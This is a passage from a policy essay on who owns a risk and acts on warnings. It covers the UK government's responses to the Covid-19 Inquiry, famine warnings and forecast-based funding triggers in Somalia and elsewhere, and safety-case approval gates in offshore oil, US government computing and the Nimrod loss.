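Hallett made ten recommendations. She wanted each of the UK's governments to have a single ministerial committee for resilience, chaired by its leader or deputy leader. She also wanted the UK government to abolish the lead department model for whole-system emergencies and put the Cabinet Office in charge. Governments would have to respond to every exercise by publishing a report within three months and an action plan within six that listed who would take each step. Her last recommendation was an independent statutory body to advise all four governments on preparing for whole-system emergencies.

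The UK Government (2025) said in January 2025 that it "broadly" agreed. The prime minister had set up a single Cabinet committee the previous July, with the health secretary as a permanent member. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, chaired it, although Hallett had asked for the prime minister or deputy prime minister to do so. The government promised a larger role for the Cabinet Office but kept lead departments, arguing that responsibility should stay with the body that knows the subject best and has working relationships with the people involved.

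Hallett had called the statutory body her most important recommendation. *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) reports that ministers accepted the need for independent advice but did not agree to create the body. They said that the government would "always remain responsible and accountable for policy and resource allocation decisions". Hallett's body would only have advised and made recommendations, so ministers could have created it without giving up any decisions. Their objection would be a good one against a body that could give departments orders or spend their money. Without such powers, Hallett's body might have had little effect unless ministers had to respond to its recommendations.

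The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), a progress update from July, states that the Cabinet Office now leads on each whole-system risk jointly with the relevant department. Officials from both also jointly chair some of the boards that oversee these risks. The update lists the recommendation for a single committee as closed, although the committee's chair is different from the one recommended.

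Joint leadership deserves some scepticism, because the 2017 readiness board already had it. The unit that paused most of its other work for Yellowhammer was part of the Cabinet Office, the department that Hallett wants in charge. A stronger Cabinet Office could settle arguments between the health department and the Treasury, but ministers would also turn to it first for staff in the next crisis. The government's case depends more on the new Cabinet committee, to which the boards can escalate problems, but the committee will help only if it keeps meeting.

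The government has also written internal plans for each catastrophic risk, with thresholds for when the Cabinet Office should take over. The thresholds resemble triggers, but they are only indicative, and the prime minister still decides whether to act on them. They also apply only once an emergency is developing, so they would not have restarted the work that stopped in 2019.

### The second report and the record since

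The Inquiry's second report, published on 20 November 2025, covers decisions during the pandemic. According to Garden Court North's *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes*, a summary by barristers who represent bereaved families, locking down on 16 March 2020 instead of a week later would have cut first-wave deaths by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. The prime minister already had the authority to impose a lockdown, so a better lead department model would not have removed the main obstacle to imposing it sooner.

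The UK Government (2026) responded to the report's 19 recommendations in March 2026, again agreeing "broadly". It pointed to a revised crisis manual, the Amber Book, which provides for two Cabinet committees by default in a major emergency, one for strategy and one for operations. It declined to make children's rights impact assessments a legal requirement, partly because officials might turn them into a "mechanical recitation of points", which is also a risk with duties to reply.

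The government's July 2025 update marked two of the first ten recommendations as closed. A month later, the campaign group Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice told supporters in *From grief to justice* (2025) that the government had implemented eight. Some of the difference may come from ongoing work, such as regular exercises, which an official could count as implemented but not closed. But the government had not abolished lead departments or created the statutory body, as two of the ten recommended, so eight could be right only if it had fully carried out all the others.

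Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK has since become less satisfied. In September 2026 it launched its *Inquiry Recommendations Tracker*, which rates the response to each recommendation from "on track" to "rejected". The group argues that governments have fully implemented few recommendations from past health inquiries, in part because ministers face too little pressure. The government launched its own public dashboard in November 2025, through the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) page, and redesigned it in November 2026. Having both sets of ratings is useful because the government has an interest in calling a recommendation finished and the families have an interest in keeping up the pressure, although neither tracker can make a department act.

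### Analysis, transmission and reception

Ikani rates the British handling of Covid-19 as a significant failure on analysis and politics and a complete failure on process. The analytical grade reflects Britain's reliance on planning for flu. Covid-19 patients could be infectious for longer than flu patients and more often had no symptoms, and there were no adaptable antiviral drugs like those available for flu.

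The other two grades, for process and politics, depend largely on events in 2020. Under process, Ikani lists unstructured scientific advice, poor data sharing and groupthink about letting the virus spread in a managed way. Under politics, the evidence is that ministers underestimated the virus, worried about the economy and delayed unpopular measures.

Calling the years before 2020 a complete failure of process seems too harsh. The general warning reached successive health secretaries, and ministers asked for some sensible work after Cygnus. But the starkest finding did not come up at the ministers' meeting, and many of the organisations that would have to cope with a pandemic never saw the report. The ministers' three requests in 2017 were also lost on their way down to officials, a failure that Ikani's process dimension does not cover because it concerns warnings going up to decision-makers.

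Before 2020, ministers agreed that a pandemic was the country's greatest risk but then let the preparedness work lapse. Ikani quotes a 2021 parliamentary inquiry, which found long-term preparedness "constantly prone to being sacrificed to the short-term demands that predominate in government".

### How much a better owner could have helped

A stronger owner would have helped most with the work that any severe respiratory pandemic requires. More capacity in social care, properly fitted protective equipment and plans for staff absence would have been useful against Covid-19, even though officials designed them for flu. Hallett says only that better preparation might have avoided some of the harm to people and financial cost, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

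Finishing all 22 lessons would not have given the country a system for mass testing and contact tracing. No exercise in any of the four nations had practised these measures, or a lockdown, for a new disease on a pandemic scale. Such a system would also have been hard to justify to the Treasury when the official worst case for a new disease was 200 deaths. The assessment therefore accounts for much of the failure, and a duty to act on it would not have corrected its figures.

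Better ownership might still have exposed the mistake. Exercises between 2003 and 2016 had repeatedly raised testing, isolation and border controls. According to Hallett, nobody in the health department or Public Health England considered the Alice and Cygnus exercises together and asked how the country might stop a new disease that could cause a pandemic. Somebody accountable for both would have had good reason to ask. The ministers' request for a wider range of scenarios could have led to the same question if anyone had followed it up.

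But more authority for the health department alone could have made things worse. The department owned the risk and had chosen SARS as the model for a new disease, so it was poorly placed to challenge that assumption, though there is no sign that it chose SARS to make its own job easier. With more money and power, it might only have produced a more thorough flu plan, and the government virtually abandoned its existing flu strategy as soon as Covid-19 arrived. The Secretariat did not commission an outside review of the risk assessment until January 2021. The reviewers, from the Royal Academy of Engineering, recommended a range of scenarios for every risk, and the 2022 assessment included more general pandemic scenarios.

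## Famine warnings, and funding released by triggers agreed in advance

British ministers could easily postpone preparing for the next pandemic because they had no date for it. Famine forecasters can usually be more precise about timing, because a famine develops over months as rains fail, prices rise and families sell their animals, and specialists monitor each stage. In Somalia they warned of danger for eleven months before the United Nations declared a famine in July 2011, but the aid system mobilised only after the declaration. Agencies have since tried using triggers agreed in advance, so that a forecast releases the money. These triggers have made some payments much faster, but they still cover only a small part of the need and depend on forecasts that can be wrong.

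### Eleven months of warnings

The warnings came mainly from the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the American aid agency USAID funded, and a Somali food security unit run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* describes the warnings as notable for their timeliness, quantity and quality. They included a specific famine warning in March 2011, which gave donors and agencies four months before famine was declared.

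The UN declared famine in two regions of southern Somalia on 20 July 2011 and in four more areas over the next two months. Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, cite an estimate of 258,000 deaths and point out that agencies did not expand their work until the declaration, when it was by definition too late to prevent a famine.

The World Food Programme (WFP) formally owned the response. Under the UN's system for coordinating aid, it was the "provider of last resort" for food, which obliged it to do its utmost to ensure an adequate response. But WFP had left southern and central Somalia in January 2010, after repeated attacks on its staff and shortly before a UN report alleged that others were diverting its food. Al Shabaab, the armed Islamist group that controlled the area, then banned it from returning. *Managing Famine Risk*, a report by Bailey (2013) for the think tank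 Chatham House, describes how WFP nevertheless kept the role. Nobody gave the job to an organisation that could reach the people at risk. The group of food agencies WFP led did not meet in the last five months of 2010, when the first warnings were arriving. It met twice in early 2011 and then not again until just before the declaration.

War and politics explain much of the failure. Seal and Bailey regard the war as the main reason the food crisis became a famine. Western donors wanted to weaken al Shabaab, and funding for southern and central Somalia fell by half between 2008 and 2011. Under American law, aid workers risked up to 15 years in prison if al Shabaab captured their supplies. Agencies thought it was politically unrealistic to ask for more money, so they did not increase their appeals.

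Earlier money could probably have saved some lives, because the Red Cross, Médecins Sans Frontières, the Somali Red Crescent and several Islamic charities were still working in the area. Some analysts think famine may have been unavoidable even so, given how few agencies could enter. The Kenyan government also responded slowly to the same drought in its own northern drylands, and Al Shabaab does not explain that delay.

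### Why waiting was safer for officials

Bailey argues that delay was often sensible for the decision-makers. An official who released money for a crisis that never came could expect colleagues to trace the decision back to them, and their career would probably suffer. Nobody expected to lose a job for waiting until the danger was certain. Officials in different capitals could also hope that another donor would pay first, and many had never met their counterparts. Some warning systems issued less severe warnings than FEWS NET, and Bailey suspects that decision-makers used the disagreement as an excuse to wait, though that motive is hard to prove.

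A British fund shows how the same incentive can affect a minister. In 2010 the UK government gave £4 million to a fund run by 15 charities, which decided how to spend it without asking a minister. They made their first grants for the East African drought in February 2011 and a second round in April. British charities could not launch their joint public appeal until 8 July, when there was enough media interest. An evaluation found that in slow-developing emergencies the fund was more than 20 times faster than its members' next best source of outside money.

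A government review recommended expanding the fund, but ministers withdrew their support. Its replacement was open to approved charities for the first 72 hours of an emergency, which suits an earthquake better than a drought. The Secretary of State made the final decisions, and had also insisted on approving all humanitarian spending during the 2011 crisis.

The ownership explanation does not fit this case well, because the minister met all four tests of an owner: he was named, had legal authority, had a budget and answered to Parliament. But he was more likely to be criticised for wasting money than for waiting, so personal responsibility gave him a reason to be slow. The charities had less to fear from voters. Ministers can reasonably reply that an elected person should answer for public money, and that a £4 million fund does not show that charities would handle hundreds of millions as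 well. Still, making somebody answerable will speed up a response only if that person also has to answer for doing nothing.

### The cost-loss rule

A simple rule from weather forecasting shows how far such incentives can distort a decision. Let *p* be the probability of famine, *C* the cost of acting early and *L* the loss that early action would avoid. Acting costs *C* whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if there is no famine and *L* if there is one, so its average cost is *p* × *L*. It is therefore better to act when:

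*p* > *C* / *L*

*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) applies the rule to rain. If the chance of rain is 10 per cent, people should take precautions only if they cost less than 10 per cent of the damage they would prevent.

Suppose that early action against a famine costs 10 and avoids a loss of 100. These numbers, like all those in the table below, are illustrative. Society should act whenever the probability of famine exceeds 10 per cent. At exactly 10 per cent, nine out of ten payments would be unnecessary on average, but the policy would still break even, because ten payments of 10 equal the loss avoided in one famine.

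The official who decides faces different losses. Suppose the official loses 4 units, through criticism and lost promotion, for a false alarm and 5 for a missed famine. Bailey notes that it can be hard to prove that officials averted a crisis rather than exaggerated it. If an averted famine looks like a false alarm, the official loses 4 by acting whether or not the danger was real, and so waits until famine is 80 per cent likely (4/5).

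| Who decides | Cost of acting early | Loss from a missed famine | Acts above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| An official whom critics blame for any early spending | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| The same official, with protection from most of that blame | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| The same official, facing dismissal for a missed famine | 4 | 80 | 5% |

When the probability is between 10 and 80 per cent, the official in the second row will believe the forecast, understand the danger and still wait. Better forecasts help only if they push the probability above 80 per cent, which for a famine may happen too late. Proof that the danger was real would help more. If critics blamed the official only for actual false alarms, the threshold would fall to 4/(4 + 5), or about 44 per cent.

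The last row shows the risk of a heavy penalty. Bailey discusses a proposal to make one person in each lead agency responsible for the agency's duty as provider of last resort, with dismissal for the worst failures. He supports individual accountability but asks whether such people might overreact to protect themselves. In this example they would overreact, acting at half the probability that justifies action.

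The rule leaves out some good reasons to wait. Forecasts improve as the season goes on, and a late response still saves some people. If a late response would prevent 60 of the 100 deaths, acting early would prevent only 40 more, and society's threshold would rise to 25 per cent, before counting the cost of the late response. Bailey therefore suggests starting with cheap measures that are useful even if the crisis never comes, and spending more as the danger becomes clearer.

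### How a trigger works

Anticipatory action means giving help based on a forecast instead of waiting for the damage. Under a trigger-based scheme, agencies and donors choose a forecast, set a threshold, agree what each agency will do and put the money aside. When the forecast crosses the threshold, the money is released. Kenya's Hunger Safety Net Programme, an example in *Five levels of famine prevention*, works similarly. When a measure of drought crosses a set level, the programme pays more people and increases the payments.

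A trigger lets officials set the rule for releasing money before any particular payment is at stake. They can then choose a threshold closer to the 10 per cent that the cost-loss rule gives for society, and anyone who later releases money for a false alarm can say that they followed the agreed rule. Bailey sees the same advantage in triggers, which shield the decision from politics and from cautious officials.

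He also doubts that triggers can do everything. The right response to a food crisis depends on a detailed assessment that nobody can complete in advance, and donors dislike promising money for activities they have not seen. He expects realistic triggers to be modest, perhaps releasing enough to pay for a rapid analysis.

Somalia had tried a weaker version after the 2011 famine, with a dashboard that compared warning signs against set thresholds. *From early warning to early action in Somalia*, a study of its use in the 2016–17 drought, reports wide agreement that the dashboard was valuable, but also that an accountability framework was difficult to set up. A dashboard can show everyone that the country has crossed a threshold without establishing who has to respond.

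### The Somalia rule in June 2020

The UN's later rule for Somalia releases funding when projections of hunger meet a set trigger. It uses the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a five-phase scale on which phase 3 is crisis, phase 4 emergency and phase 5 famine. Every quarter, FEWS NET and the Somali food security unit project how many people will be in each phase. *Anticipatory Action Somalia*, a summary by the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA), sets out the trigger. More than 20 per cent of the population must be projected to be in phase 3 or worse, and either that share must be expected to grow by a further 5 per cent or more than 2.5 per cent of people must be projected to be in phase 4 or worse.

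In June 2020 the projection for phase 3 or worse was 22 per cent, which satisfied the main condition. OCHA reports that the country had met the trigger, so at least one of the additional conditions must have held too. The UN's emergency relief coordinator then released $15 million from the Central Emergency Response Fund, a pool that donors pay into in advance.

The plan was designed for drought, but locusts, floods and Covid-19 were driving the deterioration. The rule still released funding because it counts people facing hunger, whereas a rainfall trigger might have released nothing. The agreed activities were broad enough to be useful, since they included locust control and infection prevention as well as cash and water supplies.

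A trigger based on the number of hungry people, though, may release no money until a fifth of the population is close to crisis. The projections crossed the threshold again in February 2021, this time because of an approaching drought. The Centre for Humanitarian Change's *Anticipatory action to mitigate drought-induced crises* (2022) reconstructs the warnings from that period and concludes that agencies could have acted as early as August or September 2020, when forecasters expected two poor rainy seasons in a row and FEWS NET issued an alert. That was about five months before the UN's trigger was met, although some work funded by the June payment may still have been under way.

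The same researchers interviewed nearly 30 people in each of Somalia and Kenya. Agencies had many funds ready for drought, but in most cases the money was released in response to an emergency rather than a forecast. Despite credible warnings, the aid system largely failed to act early enough or on a large enough scale. Local people and community networks were usually the first to respond, often with their own money.

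### What early payments achieve

The best evaluations concern floods, which are easier to study because the danger comes and goes within weeks. In July 2020 WFP sent about two weeks' food money by mobile phone to 23,434 poor households along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh. On 4 July the first trigger, a forecast of extreme flow ten days ahead, set off preparations such as phoning households to check their details. On 11 July the second trigger, a forecast that the river would rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger level, released the cash. More than half the households had it by 14 July, three days before the expected peak. The previous year, cash from the same UN fund had arrived 100 days after the flood peaked.

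*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) compared these households with others on the same lists that had not received the cash. WFP had hired only one mobile-payment company and could not pay people without an active account there. Households that received the cash were 62 per cent less likely to recall going a whole day without eating during the flood. They were also more likely to have moved people and animals to safety, and three months later their children were 5 per cent more likely to be eating three meals a day.

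The comparison is careful but not randomized. Pople and colleagues could not check whether the two groups had similar incomes or wealth beforehand. More importantly, they compared early cash with no cash, so their results combine the benefit of getting money with the benefit of getting it early.

In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of timing. They randomly assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive the same payment either within days of a flood's peak or about four to six weeks later. Before the later payments went out, households that had received early cash scored 2.4 per cent higher on a measure of diet, were 4.2 percentage points more likely to have an acceptable diet, and were less depressed. Once everyone had been paid, the groups looked similar, so the early group had been better off for some weeks without being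 worse off later.

These benefits are real but much smaller than in the worked example, which set a loss of 100 against a cost of 10. The payments were also small, at $115 in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh. In north-eastern Nigeria, International Rescue Committee and IFPRI's *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* found that cash improved food security whether it arrived before or after a flood. Timing probably matters more in a famine, when a family that sells its last animals in March may have nothing left by July, but a trial of flood payments cannot show this. Christian and colleagues cite a study of drought in Niger that found similar benefits from early transfers.

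### False alarms and missed events

The floods in these two trials arrived as forecast, so the trials show what early cash does after a correct forecast but not what losses follow a false alarm. Christian and colleagues also chose recipients before the flood in both groups, so they did not test whether agencies that pay early miss more victims or pay more people who turn out to be safe. WFP acknowledges in a brief on the trials that acting before a shock can make targeting less accurate.

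Cash sent to a poor family before a flood that never comes still buys food, although the money could have done good elsewhere. Moving emergency stocks to the wrong district achieves much less. Agencies can therefore justify a lower threshold for sending cash than for measures that are useless without a disaster.

Repeated false alarms could do further harm if people stop listening to warnings. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) explores this with computer models of flood warnings. In one model, false alarms reduce the public's trust, and people prepare less for later floods. Forecasters then do best with a fairly high threshold for issuing warnings, even when precautions cost nothing. In an older model, false alarms have no such effect. Because the result follows from the assumption that false alarms reduce trust, it is a reason to measure how donors and households react, but not evidence that they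 react this way.

Missed events are harder to see, because no payment goes out and there may be nobody to complain. A trigger can miss an event because its threshold is too high, its forecast measures the wrong thing, or the area it covers is too large. The Centre for Humanitarian Change raises the last problem in Somalia and Kenya, where a severe local crisis may barely change a national figure. If a district has a tenth of the country's population, and 60 per cent of its people are in crisis but nobody elsewhere is, the national share is 6 per cent, below the UN's 20 per cent threshold.

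Modelling choices can also determine whether a forecast puts a place above or below a threshold. *CERES* (2026) describes a new system that estimates the probability of food crises in 43 regions. When its author varied the model's main settings by 20 per cent either way, four regions changed alert level. The system's findings are purely advisory and no fund relies on them, but if one did, the choice of settings would determine whether those four regions received money.

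### Overrides and pressure on the forecasters

Most triggers leave somebody a chance to intervene. In Somalia the UN can release money in several stages, and OCHA calls the plan a "living document" that agencies can adapt as they learn. Some discretion is sensible, because drought-resistant seed would be no use in a flooded valley. But an official who can quietly stop a payment faces the same incentives as before, and may block anything below 80 per cent.

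A written override would change those incentives, because refusing to pay would become as traceable as paying. Bailey recommends that organisations record and justify their decisions on warnings whether or not they respond. Officials should also be able to release money when the danger is obvious but the forecast is below the threshold. Both floods in the trials crossed their thresholds and WFP paid, so neither trial shows how often officials use such powers or whether they use them well.

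People who cannot override a trigger may try to influence the number that sets it off. Before the Iraq war, leaders who wanted support for a policy put pressure on analysts, but famine analysts can face pressure either to raise their estimates or to lower them. Bailey reports that the Ethiopian government routinely lowered its yearly estimates of how much food aid people needed, then had to raise them, which delayed the response. In Niger, President Mamadou Tandja refused to acknowledge a food crisis in 2005 and said his people "look well fed".

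Agencies and donors sometimes have reason to exaggerate. In 2012 they were keen to show that they had learned from Somalia, and money for a food crisis in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, came unusually early. FEWS NET expected the area to get no worse than phase 3, but the European Commission and at least two large charities raised the possibility of famine. Parts of East Africa were then in phase 4, and some aid workers felt that donors had forgotten them.

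Neither case involved an automatic payment. A rule that pays at 21 per cent and not at 19 gives everyone, including the agencies that would receive the money, a stronger interest in small changes to the projection. River levels are much harder to manipulate, and anyone can check the gauge afterwards. But a river gauge cannot measure hunger, and it would not have captured the combination of locusts, floods and Covid-19 that set off the Somalia rule. When a trigger has to rely on expert judgement, the experts need protection from pressure by both governments and recipients, and should publish enough of their working for outsiders to check it.

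A trigger also stops working if its data stop. The Somalia rule needs a new projection every quarter, and one of its two suppliers, FEWS NET, depended on the US government alone for its funding. The US freeze on foreign aid took FEWS NET offline in January 2025, and it did not resume publishing for months. *CERES* would not have fully replaced the lost analysis, because it takes its own data from public bodies such as NASA, WFP and the IPC.

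### Forecasts without money in 2026

By late 2026 analysts were again issuing regular warnings about Somalia, but agencies had far less to spend. In August WFP's acting head, Carl Skau, said the agency had only a tenth of the resources in Somalia that it had in 2022, when it helped to avert a famine, according to Associated Press' *Somalia faces renewed hunger crisis* (2026). Xinhua's *WFP warns of critical funding shortfalls as climate risks surge in Somalia* (2026) reports that from October WFP expected to help fewer than 5 per cent of Somalis in emergency hunger. During the 2022–23 drought it had reached more than four million people a month.

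WFP's figures for October to December put 5.4 million people, a third of Somalia's population, in phase 3 or worse. Nearly 1.5 million of them, roughly 9 per cent of the population, were in emergency hunger. The country was far past the 2020 rule's thresholds for releasing money. An IPC update on 25 November lowered the total to 5.3 million. allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026) reports that the risk of famine had receded in the city of Baidoa, although displaced people there were still in phase 4.

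The strong El Niño of 2026, a warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall around the world, tested early funding more widely. In June FAO and WFP launched their first joint appeal for money to act before the damage, asking for $202 million. The appeal was meant to protect 8.8 million people in 22 countries, according to WFP's *Bracing for El Niño*. By late September they had received about $40 million, according to Roberts (2026) in *The Forecast Worked. The Money Did Not*, a newsletter that campaigns for more aid. Such an appeal is a request, so each donor can wait for another to pay. In October the UN's relief chief released more than $50 million from the emergency fund for 11 countries.

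Honduras had $4 million set aside, to be released when a forecast met an agreed trigger. That happened in March, months before the government declared an emergency. But the plan covered at most 65,000 people in two departments. In September the UN and its partners appealed for $60 million to help 538,000 people across the country, more than eight times as many. The trigger worked as intended, but its designers had fixed the scale of the plan before anyone knew how bad the drought would be.

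Donors have so far shown little interest in setting aside larger sums. *COP31 Outcome* (Roberts, 2026) reports that no country pledged El Niño aid at the UN climate summit in November. At the same summit, the UN launched a platform for disaster risk financing, meant to make aid faster and more predictable (WFP, *UN Launches Disaster Risk Financing Platform at COP31*). WFP plans to help 91 million people in 2027, down from 103 million in 2026, because funding has not kept up with need. According to its outlook, carried by allAfrica (2026), nearly 72 per cent of the $12.15 billion it requires is for emergency response.

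## Safety cases: activities that cannot proceed until someone accepts the risk

Many dangers, unlike drought, begin only when somebody starts something, such as an oil platform or an AI model, and a rule can make that person wait for approval. Such a rule is called an approval gate, and in several industries the operator passes it by presenting a safety case. British offshore oil and American government computing both have a record of using gates. The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 is the strongest argument against trusting them too much, because the aircraft had a signed safety case. AI companies have started to adopt the method, so far mostly under rules they set themselves.

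### From argument to signature

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe how a safety case usually informs a decision: somebody produces it, somebody reviews it and somebody decides. They also expect the operator to keep it up to date.

1. The operator, meaning the organisation that wants to proceed, makes the argument. It says what would count as safe enough, breaks that down into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. It also states the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who will have access to an AI model.
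2. A reviewer looks for weaknesses. The smaller claims might all be true without adding up to safety, or the evidence for one of them might be thin. The reviewer may repeat some of the operator's tests.
3. A named person or body accepts or refuses. Accepting means agreeing that the residual risk is tolerable. A regulator often does both this and the review.
4. The operator monitors the conditions. If a safeguard fails or the activity changes, the argument may no longer hold, and the operator has to revise it.

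A safety case has to explain why its tests were the right ones to run, because a reviewer most needs to challenge that explanation. A company could pass a dozen tests without ever giving it, so test results alone are not a safety case.

Buhl and colleagues also note that a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until somebody shows otherwise. This shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to proceed. In Beirut, customs officials had to convince somebody that the ammonium nitrate was dangerous, and it stayed in the hangar while they failed to do so. If storing it had required an accepted safety case, the port would first have had to convince somebody that the hangar was a safe place for it.

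| What the evidence shows | If others must prove danger | If the operator must prove safety |
|---|---|---|
| Clear danger | The activity stops if somebody with authority acts | The activity does not start |
| Not enough to tell | The activity goes on | The activity does not start |
| Clear safety | The activity goes on | The activity starts |

When an activity cannot proceed until someone accepts the risk, the company that wants to proceed also has to find the risk's owner. The Lebanese customs directors, who gained nothing personally by persisting, spent three years writing to judges who said the matter was not theirs. A company that cannot earn money until it has a signature will quickly find out whose signature it needs, and will complain loudly if nobody can tell it.

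When the evidence is unclear (the middle row of the table), a gate also blocks harmless projects. Suppose 100 proposals have unclear evidence and 5 of them would end in disaster. A gate that refuses all 100 prevents 5 disasters and blocks 95 harmless projects, so it is worthwhile only if the harm from a disaster is more than 19 times the value of a harmless project (95/5). The actual loss is usually smaller, because some operators will get better evidence. This trade-off explains why gates are common for reactors and rare for reminder letters.

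The obvious weakness of a safety case is that the operator writes it. This is efficient because the operator knows the most about the activity, but the operator also wants the activity approved. Buhl and colleagues report criticism that safety cases give false assurance, since a good one is very hard to write and hard to review.

### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by the oil company Occidental, and killed 167 people. The day shift had taken a pump out of service and removed its safety valve for maintenance. The night shift did not know the valve was missing and started the pump. After the first explosion, two neighbouring platforms kept producing into a shared pipeline, and this helped feed the fire.

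Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and made 106 recommendations in his November 1990 report. He criticised the way Occidental informed each shift about equipment that another shift had taken apart. He also criticised the government inspectors' visits as too superficial to test whether the platform was safe. The inspectors worked for the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for encouraging oil production. In 1991, the government moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator.

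Cullen's main proposal was to require each operator to show in writing that it had identified and controlled the major hazards on its installation. The older rules had mostly specified equipment and procedures, which an operator could follow without asking what might destroy the platform. The idea predated Cullen, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

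Parliament responded with the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992. They require a "duty holder" for each installation, normally the operator of a production platform or the owner of a mobile drilling rig, to write a safety case. The installation may not operate until HSE has accepted the case. Platforms already running had until November 1995 to obtain acceptance. A duty holder must submit a revised case before making a major change.

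This arrangement separates owning the risk from deciding whether the activity can proceed, two jobs that people often confuse. The duty holder owns the risk because it is named in law, runs the installation, can pay for fixes and can face prosecution. HSE decides whether to accept the safety case, and the activity cannot proceed until it does. The legal duty to keep workers safe stays with the company after HSE accepts the case, so neither can say that safety was the other's job.

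British law also sets the standard that the duty holder has to meet. It must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which engineers shorten to ALARP. A further precaution is required unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If *C* is the cost of the precaution, *Δp* the reduction in the probability of an accident, *L* the loss from that accident and *D* a factor greater than 1, the operator must take the precaution whenever:

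*C* < *D* × *Δp* × *L*

A hypothetical valve that costs £2 million and prevents an expected £1 million of harm would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. With *D* set at 3, the operator would have to install it, because £2 million is less than £3 million. The factor favours safety, as does the burden of proof.

It is hard to establish whether the safety case regime has saved lives. HSE had accepted a safety case for every installation by the November 1995 deadline, and no accident on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened on a British installation since. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because such accidents were always rare. If they happened once every 40 years on average, there would be a 46 per cent chance of having none in the 31 years since 1995, even if safety cases had no effect.

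Smaller accidents are a better test of safety cases because they happen more often. Recorded leaks of oil and gas have fallen a long way since the 1990s, but production has fallen too, and safety cases were introduced at the same time as a new regulator and new emergency valves on pipelines. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 installations and found widespread problems in how companies maintained safety-critical equipment, even though those companies had all had their safety cases accepted. Across industries, Buhl and colleagues find little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

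The offshore regime deserves credit mainly for a change that can be checked directly. After 1995, no company could run a platform in British waters without first submitting a safety case to a regulator that could reject it. No such requirement existed when Piper Alpha caught fire.

### The official who signs

Before an American government agency switches on a computer system, a senior employee called the authorising official must decide whether the remaining security risk is acceptable. Under guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the official should receive a description of the system's protections, an assessor's report on whether they work, and a plan with dates for fixing any that don't. The official can authorise the system, with or without conditions, or refuse.

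The official may delegate nearly all of the work to staff, but not the decision or the signature. The official must be a government employee, even when a contractor runs the system, and usually controls the system's budget or is responsible for the work it supports. On paper, this role meets the four tests of an owner more closely than any other. The approval is also an internal gate, because the official works for the agency that wants the system.

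In November 2014, the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, reported that 11 major systems were running without a valid signed authorisation and recommended that the director consider shutting them down. The agency kept them running, and in 2015 it disclosed that intruders had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people.

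The missing signatures probably did not cause the theft. The intruders had copied the background files that summer, so a shutdown in November would have come too late, and signing an authorisation would not in itself have kept them out of the network. But the case does show that the agency had stopped enforcing the rule against operating systems without authorisation. It kept 11 of them running because shutting them down would have interrupted services that people relied on.

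An approval requirement is harder to enforce on something already in use. Refusing a new oil platform costs the operator future income, but switching off a working system hurts people immediately, and the official who does it will have to explain why. The offshore regulations dealt with this by giving existing platforms a fixed period to comply and then enforcing the deadline.

### The Nimrod safety case

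On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), which the government commissioned from the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why nobody had prevented the accident. It found that the aircraft had a safety case, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

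The Nimrod safety case was prepared between April 2001 and March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the Haddon-Cave Review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave nevertheless called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces his conclusion that a safety case drawn up with proper care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230.

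According to the Review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open", meaning that it had not finished dealing with them, and 30 per cent without a classification, yet gave its customer the impression that the job was complete. The project team, which had handed management of the task to a relatively junior person, signed the work off. QinetiQ, whose job was to check the work, supported the sign-off without reading BAE Systems' reports.

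Every step of the approval gate therefore took place, from the operator's argument to the review and the acceptance. But each party could assume that the other two were doing the real checking, and a second check adds very little if it makes the first checker less careful. The project team had a manufacturer that knew the aircraft and an independent adviser, while the adviser had a manufacturer and a customer who both seemed satisfied.

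The underlying assumption was that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* highlights Haddon-Cave's description of the work as archaeology, in which people searched old documents for proof that the aircraft was safe rather than for places where it might not be. He also wrote that the Ministry had "outsourced its thinking". If everyone involved knows that the aircraft will fly on Monday regardless of what is in the document, they come to treat the document as a chore.

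The Ministry was also reorganising to save money. Chapter 13 of *The Nimrod Review* describes a target to cut the defence logistics organisation's output costs by 20 per cent in five years, and argues that the resulting changes weakened the airworthiness system and distracted people from safety. Haddon-Cave said in a 2013 speech, published by the UK Judiciary as *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, that the organisation had become so complex it was hard to work out who was responsible for what.

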